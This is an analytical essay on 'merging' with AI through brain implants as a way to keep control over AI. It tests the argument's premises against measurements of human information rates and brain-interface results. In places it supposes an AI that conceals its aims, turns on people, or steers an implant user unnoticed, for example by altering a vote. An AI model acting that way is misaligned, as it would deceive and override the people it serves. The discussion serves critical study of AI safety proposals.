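# Merging with AI as a safety strategy, and who decides when a person and a machine share control

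## The proposal to stay in control by merging with AI

Merging with AI, known in Silicon Valley as "the merge", is the idea that people should join with artificial intelligence so closely and lastingly that person and machine act as one agent. Supporters have several motives, and the one related to AI safety is control. They expect machines to become far more capable than people, and they think people can keep a say over the future only by becoming part of the machines. The usual means is a device in or near the brain. Elon Musk started Neuralink with this in mind. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in favour of a merge in 2017 and has since co-founded Merge Labs. Whether the proposal would keep people in control depends on who decides what a person and a machine do together.

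### Interfaces, shared control and alignment

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that turns brain activity into commands or text, stimulates the brain, or does both. One of the best-known users is Noland Arbaugh, who was paralysed from the neck down in an accident in 2016. In *The Merge*, a cover story for LIFE magazine, the journalist Ashlee Vance describes how Arbaugh became Neuralink's first patient in January 2024. A surgeon removed a circular piece of his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement. The electrodes pick up electrical signals from nearby neurons, and the implant sends them wirelessly to a computer. Software then turns the signals into cursor movements, so Arbaugh can move the cursor by thinking of where it should go.

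Brain signals are noisy, so software can help by inferring what the user wants as well as translating the signals. If a user wants to open a folder and the signal amounts to "roughly up and to the left", a program can guess which folder the user wants and adjust the cursor's path towards it. This is shared control, an arrangement in which a person's input and a machine's own policy (the rule by which it picks its next action) together determine what happens. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI expects brain interfaces to work this way, with AI that can "interpret intent", adjust to each user and keep working when the brain signals are sparse and noisy.

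An AI system is aligned if it pursues what the people it serves want or ought to want, even when nobody is watching. Alignment differs from control, which is people's ability to stop or redirect a system whatever its aims. People also disagree about whose wishes should count. In an interview excerpted in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), Altman said the topic always comes back to "aligned to whose values?"

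### Three things that people call merger

In its loosest sense, merging includes everyday reliance on AI tools. In *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post, Altman wrote that the merge "has already started", citing phones, social media feeds and search engines. He thought it could continue through electrodes in the brain, or through everyone becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". Everyday tools put nothing in the body, and people use them through their eyes, ears, fingers and voice. Altman's phones, feeds and search engines are odd examples of staying in control, because he chose them to illustrate the reverse: "Our phones control us and tell us what to do when." He admitted that he found the algorithms very hard to resist.

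Arbaugh's implant is read-only, meaning it carries signals out of his brain and puts nothing back. Vance writes that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain", but describes the implant moving a cursor. Any AI that Arbaugh consults still has to answer through a screen or a loudspeaker.

Most of those who expect merger to protect people have in mind a two-way implant that would read from neurons and stimulate them, while an AI system interpreted the signals and added contributions of its own. The versions that proponents describe are still plans. Subsense, a Californian start-up, wants to send charged nanoparticles into the brain through the nose and then use a cap with magnetic coils to read or stimulate neurons. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reported that the company was still running pre-clinical experiments, some of them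 on mice, and that the cap it displayed was a mock-up that did not work. Merge Labs also hopes to avoid putting hardware into brain tissue. According to Live Forever Club's *Merge Labs*, a profile that repeats the company's own text, it intends to reach neurons with molecules instead of electrodes and to carry the signals by ultrasound. "Implant" therefore refers here to any device that exchanges signals directly with neurons, with or without surgery.

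Altman has also talked about a more extreme step, uploading a whole mind to a computer. *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) quotes him calling this the "full-on-crazy version" in 2016. An uploaded mind has no living brain to join to a machine, so uploading raises different questions.

We can learn little about one kind of merger from evidence about another. Billions of people rely on their phones, but this doesn't show whether someone with a two-way implant would be in charge of it. A paralysed man's success in controlling a cursor is evidence only about signals that leave the brain.

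### From Licklider to Neuralink

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) hoped to see human brains and computers "coupled together very tightly" within a few years. He took the term "symbiosis" from biology, where it describes pairs that depend on each other, such as the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The coupling was to come from better displays, memory and programming languages, not surgery. Licklider wanted it because a machine could do the searching, calculating and graph plotting he had to do before he could think about a problem. When he kept a record of his working hours in 1957, he found that this preparation took up about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time.

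Licklider's "Man-Computer Symbiosis" already contains several parts of the modern proposal. He called people "noisy, narrow-band devices" and listed the mismatch of speed between them and computers as an obstacle. The obstacle was one of cost, because a large computer was too fast and too expensive to serve only one person, so he proposed dividing its time among many users. He wrote that people would set the goals, choose the criteria and judge the results, "at least in the early years". He contrasted this with automated systems of the day, whose remaining operators were "there more to help than to be helped".

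Licklider expected the partnership to be temporary. He conceded that machines would probably outdo the brain at most kinds of thinking eventually, and he valued symbiosis for the interim, which might last "10 or 500" years. He expected those years to be the most creative in intellectual history and offered no plan for prolonging them.

Musk, who founded Neuralink in 2016, argued that the difference in speed is dangerous. The fullest statement of his argument is in *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, a 2017 Wait But Why essay by the blogger Tim Urban, who interviewed him for it. Musk told Urban that AI is going to surpass human intelligence by a wide margin, while people communicate with computers very slowly, especially when they send information out, such as by typing on a phone. If the channel is too slow, he said, the AI is "just going to go by itself", and the more separate it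 is from us, "the more likely it is to turn on us". He believed a fast enough channel would remove the separation. He compared the result to the relation between the cortex, which does most of our deliberate thinking, and the limbic system, which supplies hunger, fear and other urges. AI would be a third layer on top of these: "It's not some thing that you offload to, it's you." He said that people who did not merge could hope at best to live "like a house cat".

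Musk also feared that a small group might monopolise AI, and wanted "billions of individual human-AI symbiotes who, collectively, make decisions about the future". In a later interview, Axios' *Elon Musk*, he again spoke of "a symbiosis with artificial intelligence" that would democratise intelligence, and again warned that humans might otherwise end up like gorillas and chimpanzees, which survive in small parts of a world that humans, a more intelligent primate, have taken over. When Urban objected that even a person with an implant would think far more slowly than a computer, Musk agreed that more bandwidth would not solve every problem, but said it was "directionally correct".

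In an interview reported by Fortune (2024), Musk said that humans communicate at a few bits per second, a bit being the information in a single yes-or-no choice, while AI can communicate at terabits (trillions of bits) per second, so for the AI "it's like talking to a tree". He expected Neuralink's users to reach a hundred bits per second, then a thousand, and "maybe" a megabit (a million bits) per second, within five years, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk* from the same interview.

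### Altman, Merge Labs and the statements of 2026

Altman's 2017 post reached a similar conclusion without relying on bandwidth. He argued that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be. "I think a merge is probably our best-case scenario," he wrote, because it would put everyone on "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". The alternative was for humanity to serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.) Altman wants common interests, which the faster channel Musk wants would not obviously create.

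Merge Labs announced its funding on 15 January 2026. Bloomberg's *Altman's Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) put the amount at $252 million, and TechInformed cited press reports that valued the company at roughly $850 million. OpenAI was among the investors, so Altman is on both sides of the deal, as chief executive of OpenAI and, "in a personal capacity", as a co-founder of Merge Labs. OpenAI's announcement gives modest reasons: brain interfaces offer new ways to communicate and learn, and a more direct way for people to express what they intend. It does not claim that they will protect anyone from AI. Bloomberg described an expectation among investors that AI will become so advanced that people will be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains.

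D. Scott Phoenix, an entrepreneur who spent years building AI, put that pressure at the centre of a 2026 TED talk in Vancouver. Phoenix told the audience that a colleague will get an implant first, and that you will hold out for a while and then give in, since "the advantages of integration will be hard to compete with" (Center for Genetics and Society, 2026, republishing a news report). Phoenix also argued from evolutionary biology. According to *Why Humans Should Merge with AI* (2026), a machine-made summary from Recall, Phoenix compared the merger to the event some two billion years ago in which one cell absorbed another and gained its mitochondria, which supply complex cells with energy. On this account, an AI that stays separate replaces people. The podcast page for Phoenix, *Why humans should merge with AI*, condenses the advice to "eat the AI". That wording casts humanity as the host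 cell, but the biology gives no reason to expect humans, rather than AI, to take that role.

Ray Kurzweil, the futurist who popularised the idea of the technological singularity, joined Subsense as an adviser in September 2026. "Ultimately we want to merge [the smartphone] with the brain," he said at the announcement, describing external devices as a barrier that slows access to AI. He presents merging more as a way to expand human thinking than as a safety measure. "We expand how we think. That's the definition of humans," he told Fortune in November.

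Saturnin Pugnet's manifesto *Phase Lock* (October 2026) brought safety back to the foreground. Pugnet calls the growing gap between what AI can do and our ability to direct it with keyboards, screens and clicks "the bandwidth problem". He believes that outside constraints on AI can hold for a few years, but that afterwards "only integration will last". He thinks humanity has a brief window in which it can still set the terms. *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, likewise ties our collective grasp on the world to an "accelerated fusion of man and machine".

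### The argument in five premises

None of these people has set out the whole case step by step. Assembled from what they have said and written, it looks like this:

1. People will lose control of AI chiefly because they exchange information with it too slowly.
2. An implant can raise that rate by orders of magnitude.
3. In the joined system the person's part decides.
4. The joined system keeps up with AI acting alone, and arrives in time.
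5. Joining is safe, because the AI part will not work against the person.

If all five premises are true, people who merge with AI stay in control. Musk argues for most of them. Altman relies mainly on something like premise 5, and Phoenix on the competitive pressure behind premise 4. Hardly anyone argues for premise 3, which proponents tend to assume when they call the AI an extension of the person.

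Premise 1 is a causal claim. Cases where people knew what they wanted from an AI system, saw it doing something else, and failed to stop it only because they could not communicate fast enough would support it. Cases with a different cause would count against it, such as overseers not understanding what they saw, a system concealing its aims, or a company willingly giving up decisions because automation was cheaper. In 2017 Musk named two dangers, a small group monopolising AI and an AI that "goes rogue". A defender of premise 1 has to show that slow communication causes them.

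Testing premise 2 requires distinguishing interface capacity from confirmed output. Interface capacity is how much neural signal a device can record or stimulate. Confirmed output is the rate, in bits per second, at which a person makes choices that they recognise and endorse as theirs. Phoenix's forecast that implants will go from 1,000 connections to a million is about capacity. The argument requires confirmed output ten, a hundred or a thousand times higher than people achieve with their hands and voices, and measurements on actual users can show whether it is rising. It would count against the premise if devices recorded more neurons but their users chose no faster, or if the brain itself turned out to limit how quickly anyone can decide.

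Testing premise 3 requires measuring actual control, meaning how much the outcome would have differed if the person had wanted something different. Experimenters can change what the person is trying to do and see whether the result changes too. If the machine's contribution settles the result either way, the premise fails, even if the person feels in control. Psychologists call this feeling the sense of agency, the experience of causing one's actions and their effects. Urban, explaining Musk's third layer, predicts that when the AI solves a problem its owner will say "I got it". The owner could say that even if the AI had done all the choosing. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whom Fortune also quotes, doubts that there would still be a person to decide: "After too many changes, the person who remains may not even be you."

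Premise 4 makes two claims, one about performance and one about dates. Evidence that a person with AI does better on some tasks than the same AI alone would support the claim about performance, provided the advantage lasts as the AI improves. Replying to Musk in 2017, a writer in The Conversation granted that people might be useful in such systems at first, but saw "less reason to include humans in the loop at all" as the technology got better. As for dates, Musk estimated in 2017 that people without disabilities could use a brain interface in eight to ten years, between 2025 and 2027. Ramez Naam, another of Urban's interviewees, thought it might take fifty years for people to start getting implants for reasons other than disability. The claim about dates can be true only if Musk's estimate is closer than Naam's, or if AI advances more slowly than Musk expects.

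Evidence that close coupling itself gives an AI its user's aims would support Premise 5, as would an independent reason to trust the AI before anyone connects it to a brain. Evidence that an AI can steer its user unnoticed would count against the premise, and a two-way implant would give a hostile or badly trained system a more direct way to do this than any screen. Urban's mostly enthusiastic essay includes the case of a hacker who changes a person's vote through the implant: "And you wouldn't know it ever happened." An AI maker with aims of its own could steer users without a hacker. Altman wrote in 2017 that the algorithms behind our phones and feeds "optimize for what their creators tell them to optimize for".

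## How fast a person can direct a machine through a brain implant

Elon Musk hoped that Neuralink's users would reach a hundred bits per second, then a thousand, and maybe a million. Premise 2, that an implant can raise the rate of communication by orders of magnitude, is true only if both the person and the device can reach rates like these. Researchers have measured the person's rate and the device's rate and found them far apart, although people often call both "bandwidth".

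### Three quantities called bandwidth

Choosing among N equally likely options gives log₂ N bits of information, so a yes-or-no choice gives 1 bit, picking one option in eight gives 3 and picking one in 1,024 gives 10. A predictable choice gives less. Someone who answers yes 99 times in 100 conveys only about 0.08 bits per answer on average, because the listener could nearly always have guessed it. The general formula weights each option by its probability p:

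H = −Σ p log₂ p

Dividing by the time in seconds gives an information rate.

To apply this to a person, someone has to decide which differences in behaviour count. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, count only differences that matter to a particular task. If a typist strikes a key in 92 milliseconds instead of 91, the text is the same, so they treat the difference as noise. In their notation the information is

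I = H(A) − H(A|C)

where A is the range of actions the person might take and C is the context, meaning the task and everything the person has done so far. The second term is the variation that remains even for an observer who knows the context, and subtracting it removes the noise.

In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, Jiang (2026) places a third quantity, decodable neural information, between a brain implant's interface capacity and the user's confirmed output. Decodable information is what a computer can work out from the recording, such as which word or movement the brain is preparing. It becomes confirmed output only if the user recognises and authorises it.

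The three quantities can differ greatly. Zheng and Meister estimate that a single neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits/s. An implant that recorded a thousand neurons, each carrying different information, could in principle collect 10,000 bits/s from someone who had not yet decided anything. Some of those signals might be revealing. Jiang gives the examples of a word that becomes active in the language system as one of several candidates, and an action that the brain prepares and then cancels. A computer could decode either one even though the person had not said the word or performed the action.

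Jiang calls the belief that confirmed output must rise with interface capacity the "BCI I/O myth" (I/O is short for input and output). More electrodes can still help a great deal, particularly when the signal is poor. It is less certain how much they help once the signal is good and the user has to keep up.

### The estimate of ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister, two neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, reviewed the better part of a century of measurements and concluded that people get through about 10 bits/s, whatever they are doing. Their main example is an expert typist who copies a handwritten manuscript at 120 words a minute, with five characters to a word. Anyone who has read the text so far can often guess the next letter, so a character of English carries only about 1 bit. That makes

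2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

In an interview with The Transmitter, the pair explained the same result by saying that the typist could produce roughly 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, which is about 10 bits because log₂ 1,000 is about 10.

Most people are slower. The New York Times (2024) cites a Finnish analysis of 136 million keystrokes from 168,000 volunteers, who averaged 51 words a minute. The same arithmetic converts this to 4.3 bits/s.

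The other activities that Zheng and Meister list range from about 5 to 50 bits/s:

| Activity | Rate (bits/s) |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a light | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the top rank | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Making fast, accurate movements in a laboratory | 10–12 |
| Solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded | 11.8 |
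| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking (17 languages) | 39 |
| Recognising objects in a half-second glimpse | 30–50 |

Zheng and Meister apply the result to Neuralink under the heading "The Musk illusion". In their view, people feel their inner life is much richer than anything they can express because they could do any one of about a thousand things in the next second, and this seems like being able to do them all at once. In practice, thoughts and actions have to come one after another, so Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits/s, and that he "could just use a telephone". The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who commented on a draft, told Scientific American that perhaps "no amount of neural engineering" could get round the limit, but that nobody really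 knows why it exists.

### Why the estimates differ

The paper's subtitle gives a rate of 10 bits/s, but its estimates range from 5 to 50, partly because they rest on different assumptions about what an observer can predict. If the 26 letters and the space bar were all equally likely, each keystroke would carry log₂ 27, or 4.75 bits, and the expert typist would be producing about 48 bits/s at the same typing speed. Zheng and Meister use the lower figure because typists rely on the predictability of English and type much more slowly when they copy random characters.

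The same issue affects speech. The figure of 39 bits/s comes from multiplying how much information each of 17 languages packs into its speech by how fast people speak it. Zheng and Meister point out that this calculation leaves in much of the redundancy of language. Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, removed more of it by using a language model to measure how surprising each word was given the previous half-minute or so of conversation. "Protein", for instance, is a fairly rare word, but not very surprising after someone has recommended eating more fish. Across almost 55,000 stretches of twelve words, English speakers averaged 4.04 bits a word and 13.2 bits/s, a third of the earlier estimate. *What Needs to be Known* (2025), a paper on comparing animal communication with human speech, assigns 39 bits/s to the sounds of language and 13 bits/s to its words.

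Neither number is a hard limit. Bergey and DeDeo measured ordinary chat, in which more than a tenth of the words carried less than half a bit each, and they say that some seconds of speech convey much more than others.

People can evidently follow English faster than they can type or say it. A reader takes in seven to nine letters during each pause of the eyes, which lasts 200 to 250 milliseconds. At 1 bit a character, the figure Zheng and Meister use for both reading and typing, that is 28 to 45 bits/s, or about three to four times the output of an expert typist. Following someone else's sentences is easier than composing your own, so this doesn't prove that anyone could write at reading speed, but it leaves open the possibility that an implant could speed up a healthy person's output a few times over.

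The choice of convention makes little difference to premise 2. Even at 50 bits/s, a person would reach only half of Musk's first target and a twentieth of his second.

### Objections from fast movement and unconscious processing

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist who studies movement, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). But he objected that the rate could be far higher if it included unconscious processes such as walking. People constantly adjust their muscles to stay upright, and counting keystrokes captures hardly any of this.

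Matt Angle, the chief executive of the implant company Paradromics, has put a number on the body's side of this. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle considers 14 major groups of joints, allows each of them ten positions, and samples them ten times a second. Describing the posture then takes

14 × log₂ 10 × 10 ≈ 465 bits/s

This counts the postures a body could adopt if every joint moved independently and every position were equally likely. Real joints move together in practised patterns, as Angle partly acknowledges, so actual movement carries less information, though it may still be well above 10 bits/s.

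Paradromics has used the calculation to support two different conclusions. Angle argues from it that the body could do much more than the mind can direct, and suggests that our thinking may be the best candidate for replacement. A shorter Paradromics article, *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential*, says that people could not manage even simple daily tasks if their brains ran at 10 bits/s. It gives the example of a pianist who reads the score, controls the pedals and listens to the result all at once.

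Jiang's account is consistent with both observations. Someone solving a Rubik's cube makes perhaps a few decisions a second about which face to turn next. Each turn also requires the fingers to grip, push and adjust, with help from the spinal cord, the sense of touch and the mechanism of the cube. These movements are fast and complicated, but they carry out a decision the person has already made.

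An implant might therefore pick up hundreds of bits per second of real information about movement. An AI system could use this information to move a robotic arm smoothly, but would learn very little from it about what the user wanted done with the arm, let alone with anything more important. Sauerbrei's is a good objection to treating 10 bits/s as the speed of the whole brain, but premise 2 is about how fast people can give directions.

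Zheng and Meister also answer a perceptual version of the objection, that the brain may unconsciously absorb far more than people can report. In their example, raising kittens among vertical stripes changed the wiring of their visual cortex. Even if the kittens learned perfectly that edges came from a 40-degree range of orientations instead of the full 180, they gained only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This is a reasonable reply about slow learning, but it doesn't address the control of movement from one moment to the next.

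### Is the body the bottleneck?

Jiang raises a more serious objection to the telephone prediction. The existing estimates all come from people using natural bodies and ordinary ways of communicating. Perhaps the brain forms plans faster than the hands and mouth can express them, in which case an implant could transmit them sooner.

Some of the evidence that Zheng and Meister review counts against this. In an experiment by W. E. Hick, people pressed a key to match whichever of two to ten lamps had lit up. The movement was much the same each time, but people took longer as the number of lamps grew, so the extra time seems to go into choosing. In a follow-up, Ray Hyman found that reaction time rose in a straight line with the number of bits, at a rate of about 5 bits/s.

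Blindfolded speedcubing separates perception from most of the movement. The competitor inspects the cube, then puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and in one record attempt the inspection took about 5.5 seconds, so the competitor absorbed information at about 12 bits/s. Solving took only a little longer than inspection, whereas inspection should have been much faster if slow hands were the main limit.

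Neither result rules out a faster stream of inner plans, because Hick's volunteers were responding to lamps and the speedcuber had to see and memorise the cube. Jiang says that the size of any such stream "remains an empirical question", but doubts that it runs orders of magnitude faster than behaviour. One reason is that mammals' brains differ in volume by a factor of several thousand, yet their rhythms have kept similar frequencies, possibly because the muscles they control work at similar speeds. A brain that evolved to run a body may have had little use for plans that arrived far faster than the body could carry them out. This evidence is suggestive at best, because no brain has evolved with an outlet other than a body.

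Researchers also have no agreed explanation for the limit. Zheng and Meister think it has to do with people's inability to pursue more than one line of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one by one. But they can't say what in the brain causes this. One simulated circuit reproduced many features of decision-making with only 2,000 neurons, and hundreds of such circuits would fit into a square millimetre of cortex. Until somebody finds the cause, it is hard to be sure that an implant could never raise the limit.

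Angle, whose company sells faster implants, concedes that if human behaviour really runs below 100 bits/s, a device with complete access to someone's thoughts could send everything that person wanted to do through a Bell Telephone modem from 1959. Angle disagrees with Zheng and Meister mainly about experience. Telling a robot to play golf is less fun than playing, and someone who has lost their sight may want to see their children's faces rather than hear them described. These are good reasons to build better implants for patients, but they are unrelated to keeping up with AI.

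Angle is also right that a slow output can require recording data at a high rate. A speed camera needs a sharp picture to read a number plate, even though the plate has only a few characters. Jiang makes the same point about neural signals, which are noisy and spread over many cells. Recording from more neurons may therefore still be useful even though people make choices slowly, but it doesn't show that they are choosing any faster.

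### A man who talked through an implant for nearly two years

The most extensive record of everyday use comes from a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. He was paralysed, and only people practised at interpreting his speech could still understand him. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026, *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*). When he tries to talk, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sounds he is attempting, and language models turn those estimates into likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000.

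He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researchers present, and kept a full-time job. He communicated 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute, or about 4.7 bits/s by the typing convention.

After each sentence the participant could correct the text and then rate it, so Card and colleagues have unusually direct evidence of how accurate he judged the output to be. The system got 53.3 per cent of the sentences completely right at the first attempt. He corrected another 12.9 per cent and rated 26.1 per cent as mostly correct. The remaining 7.7 per cent or so were wrong. He said he used "mostly correct" when at least about two-thirds of the words were right. One sentence with that rating, "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", is fluent English but isn't quite what he was trying to say.

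About a third of the sentences never reached a form he called correct, so his output was somewhat below 4.7 bits/s if we count only the sentences he confirmed. These errors may not matter much in conversation, because a friend can usually tell what he meant. They would matter more if the sentence were an instruction that a machine was about to carry out.

Accuracy was higher when he read prompted sentences. When he tried to speak aloud, the decoder got more than 99 per cent of the words right at 31 words a minute. He found mouthing the words silently less tiring and reached 50 words a minute that way, but accuracy fell to 96.5 per cent. A newer decoder raised the accuracy to 99.2 per cent.

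### Cursor rates

The same man could move a cursor by imagining hand movements. On a grid of 14 by 14 squares he reached 2.9 bits/s. Choosing one of the 196 squares conveys about 7.6 bits, so this rate is equivalent to one correct choice about every 2.6 seconds. With an eye tracker, which needs no surgery, he reached only 0.8 bits/s on the same grid. On a coarser grid of 6 by 6 squares the eye tracker was faster, at 2.59 bits/s compared with 1.67 for the implant. The eye tracker is good enough for big buttons, and he kept using it for most of the system's menus.

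Neuralink has reported higher cursor rates from a similar grid game. In May 2024 the company said that Noland Arbaugh, who cannot use his hands, reached 4.6 bits/s in his first research session with the cursor and 8.0 bits/s later. It said its own engineers reached about 10 bits/s with an ordinary mouse, so Arbaugh's later rate was about 80% of theirs.

The cursor's 8 bits/s and speech's 4.7 are measured differently, so the higher figure doesn't show that the cursor is a better way to communicate. In the grid game, a computer picks the target at random, so every correct choice counts for the full number of bits. The typing convention deducts for letters that a reader could have guessed, and if somebody used the cursor to spell out English, much of the 8 bits/s would go to those letters. The game also shows players which square to hit, so they don't have to work out what they want.

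### Paradromics' 200 bits per second

Paradromics has announced a rate of more than 200 bits/s, the highest of any company for an implant of this kind. Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues (2025) obtained the figure from two sheep and reported it in *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second*.

The researchers had implanted electrodes in each sheep's auditory cortex, which responds to sound, nine or ten months earlier. They played very short tones of different pitches and recorded from 421 channels. A neural network identified the pitch of each tone from the activity between 10 and 60 milliseconds after it began. The average rates were 201.9 bits/s for one sheep and 230.1 for the other. The best results came with tones about 10 milliseconds long. If such tones follow each other without a gap, 200 bits/s is 2 bits a tone, enough to tell four equally likely pitches apart.

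In Jiang's terms this is decodable neural information. The tones came from a loudspeaker, and the sheep did not choose them, had no message to send and could not confirm or correct the computer's reading of their brain activity. Perkins and colleagues chose hearing because sounds can change quickly enough that the animal's own behaviour would not limit the test, which makes it a sensible way to compare devices. They estimate about 10 bits/s for electrodes that rest on the surface of the brain and about 1 bit/s for electrodes inside a blood vessel, and they found that the rate they measured rose with the number of channels.

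The experiment is good evidence that more channels let a computer extract more information from a brain. According to Perkins and colleagues, a device that decodes more than an application needs can respond sooner and make fewer mistakes. Their system still exceeded 100 bits/s when they cut the delay from 56 milliseconds to 6. Both improvements would help a paralysed person trying to speak, but neither would help that person think of the next sentence sooner.

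### Restoring a channel and exceeding a healthy one

We can compare the speed of the man with ALS to the other speeds by converting them all to the typing convention. The figures for his earlier methods come from Card and colleagues, and the recommended narration speed comes from Zheng and Meister.

| Way of communicating | Words a minute | Bits/s |
|---|---|---|
| His earlier typing with a head-controlled mouse | 6.3 | 0.5 |
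| His earlier speech through an expert interpreter | 6.8 | 0.6 |
| Average typist | 51 | 4.3 |
| His speech through the implant | 56 | 4.7 |
| Expert typist | 120 | 10 |
| Narrator of an instructional presentation | 160 | 13 |

The implant made him at least eight times faster. He is now slightly faster than the average typist, but still about a third as fast as the narrator. Zheng and Meister mention earlier laboratory devices that reached 90 characters a minute for imagined handwriting, or 1.5 bits/s, and up to 62 words a minute for attempted speech. Since then, the technology has mainly become more accurate and able to work at home for years, although this comparison is between different people under different conditions.

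An implant can take someone from 6 words a minute to 56 by bypassing damaged nerves and muscles that no longer carry their speech. A healthy speaker has no such blockage, so this gain is not evidence that another improvement of the same size, to about 500 words a minute, will follow. Jiang therefore expects diminishing returns, because early gains can be large but later ones depend more and more on how quickly people can form an intention and recognise it as theirs.

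At 1 bit per character, Musk's targets of 100 and 1,000 bits/s equal 1,200 and 12,000 words a minute. A megabit per second would be 200,000 words a second, about as much as two full-length novels. A brain implant may some day transmit data at that rate, but a person could not choose or check the words that fast.

So premise 2 holds for people who have lost the ability to speak or move, and the gains for them are already large. There is no comparable evidence for healthy people, whom the merger proposal is mostly about. All users of these implants have been slower than people speaking or using a mouse normally. The figures for reading suggest that a device that bypassed the mouth and hands might still make people a few times faster. A hundredfold increase would require the brain to be making choices at a rate that no experiment has detected.

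Software can let a user do more with each selection. Jiang expects real gains from systems that predict the words a user is about to say, so that the user has fewer selections to make. Zheng and Meister imagine a paralysed woman who tells her exoskeleton "Siri: sip beer". Her command gives the robot only a few bits of information, so it has to work out which glass she means, how to grip it and how far to tilt it.

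## What the person specifies and what the machine fills in

A paralysed woman who tells her exoskeleton to "sip beer" gets the drink she wants, although the robot works out nearly everything about how to deliver it. Premise 1 is that people will lose control of AI chiefly because they exchange information with it too slowly. This premise is weaker if a few bits can be enough for control.

### Choosing a goal and choosing every movement

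Suppose eight objects stand on a table and someone wants a robotic arm to fetch one of them. Naming the object takes log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Dictating the arm's path takes far more. Matt Angle's crude method of counting body postures can be applied to an arm with seven joints, each with ten possible positions, sampled ten times a second. A reach lasting three seconds then takes

7 × log₂ 10 × 10 × 3 ≈ 700 bits

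A real arm's path takes fewer bits to specify because its joints move together, but it still takes far more than naming the object. At the 10 bits/s that Zheng and Meister estimate for human behaviour, a person could name the object in a third of a second but would need more than a minute to dictate the path.

Most of those 700 bits settle details the person doesn't care about, such as whether the robot's elbow passes a centimetre higher or lower. But if a full glass is in the way, a few of them matter a great deal, and the person didn't mention the glass when requesting the object.

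### How much of the outcome comes from the person

Information theory offers a way to divide up the result. Call the outcome Y and the person's input U. Then

H(Y) = I(Y;U) + H(Y|U)

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) explains H(Y), the entropy of the outcome, as the average "surprise" for someone who knows nothing else. The mutual information, I(Y;U), is how much of that surprise disappears once the observer learns what the person asked for, and H(Y|U) is how much remains. On a telephone line the remainder is noise, but when an AI system carries out a request, it also includes every choice the system made for itself and any effects of the outside world.

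The first term can't exceed H(U), the information in the person's input, because the outcome can't reflect more information from the input than the input contains. A 200-word instruction for a written report carries about 1,000 bits, by the typing convention of 5 bits a word. If the AI returns a 10,000-word report, which carries about 50,000 bits, the person supplied at most 2 per cent of that information, and the machine and its source material supplied the rest.

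This share is a poor measure of importance. A manager who reads the report and says yes or no to closing a factory adds a single bit, but it may be the only one the workers care about. The formula gives an upper limit on how finely a person can have shaped an outcome, but it doesn't measure whether they shaped the parts that matter.

A high value of I(Y;U) also doesn't guarantee that people get what they ask for. Suppose the robotic arm always fetches the object to the right of the requested one, or the leftmost object when someone requests the rightmost. The request still predicts the result perfectly, so the mutual information is still 3 bits, but the person never receives the requested object. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) makes the general point that swapping the labels that connect goals to outcomes leaves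 the information unchanged but can cut the success rate to zero. A user who noticed the pattern could compensate by requesting the neighbouring object on the left, but would first have to see what the arm had brought.

### Short orders and slow talkers

An employer can tell an assistant to "book the usual hotel" and get what they want because the assistant already knows which hotel, how many nights and who pays. The exoskeleton relies on the same kind of information about its user.

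Elon Musk thinks that faster human communication would help AI serve human will. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that people's low data rate would weaken the link between "collective human will" and AI. He compared the AI to someone who would like to make a plant happy, but "it's not saying a lot". He thought human output could become a thousand to a million times faster, though he declined to call this a panacea.

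The two sides make different assumptions about how much the machine can infer about what the person wants. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) offers a simple model in which the bits a person has to specify equal the total intent behind a task minus whatever the AI can infer without being told. In a task with 1,000 decisions, the person has to specify 100 if the AI correctly infers their wishes for 90 per cent of them, and 10 if it does so for 99 per cent. If the AI can't infer any, the person has to specify all 1,000 through the slow channel, and Musk's worry is justified.

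Musk supplied some good arguments for the other side. In the same conversation, he described memes as data compression, because a few words can call up everything that goes with an "idea template" the listener already has. He also conceded that compressing a thought may be healthy, since it forces people to work out what is essential. He expected people to become "far more verbose" at higher data rates, which would make some of the extra bits padding. He also pictures the simple limbic system as setting the aims of a much cleverer cortex. If that is right, a director does not need to match the capacity of what it directs.

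A slow channel can also carry a lot of information over time. Someone who averages a tenth of a bit per second, day and night, produces about 3 million bits a year, or more than 600,000 words. An AI with access to these could learn a great deal about the person's settled preferences, but less about new ones. If the employer has fallen out with the usual hotel since last month, a prediction based on past bookings will be wrong, and only a new message can correct it. A person's actual control depends heavily on such new messages.

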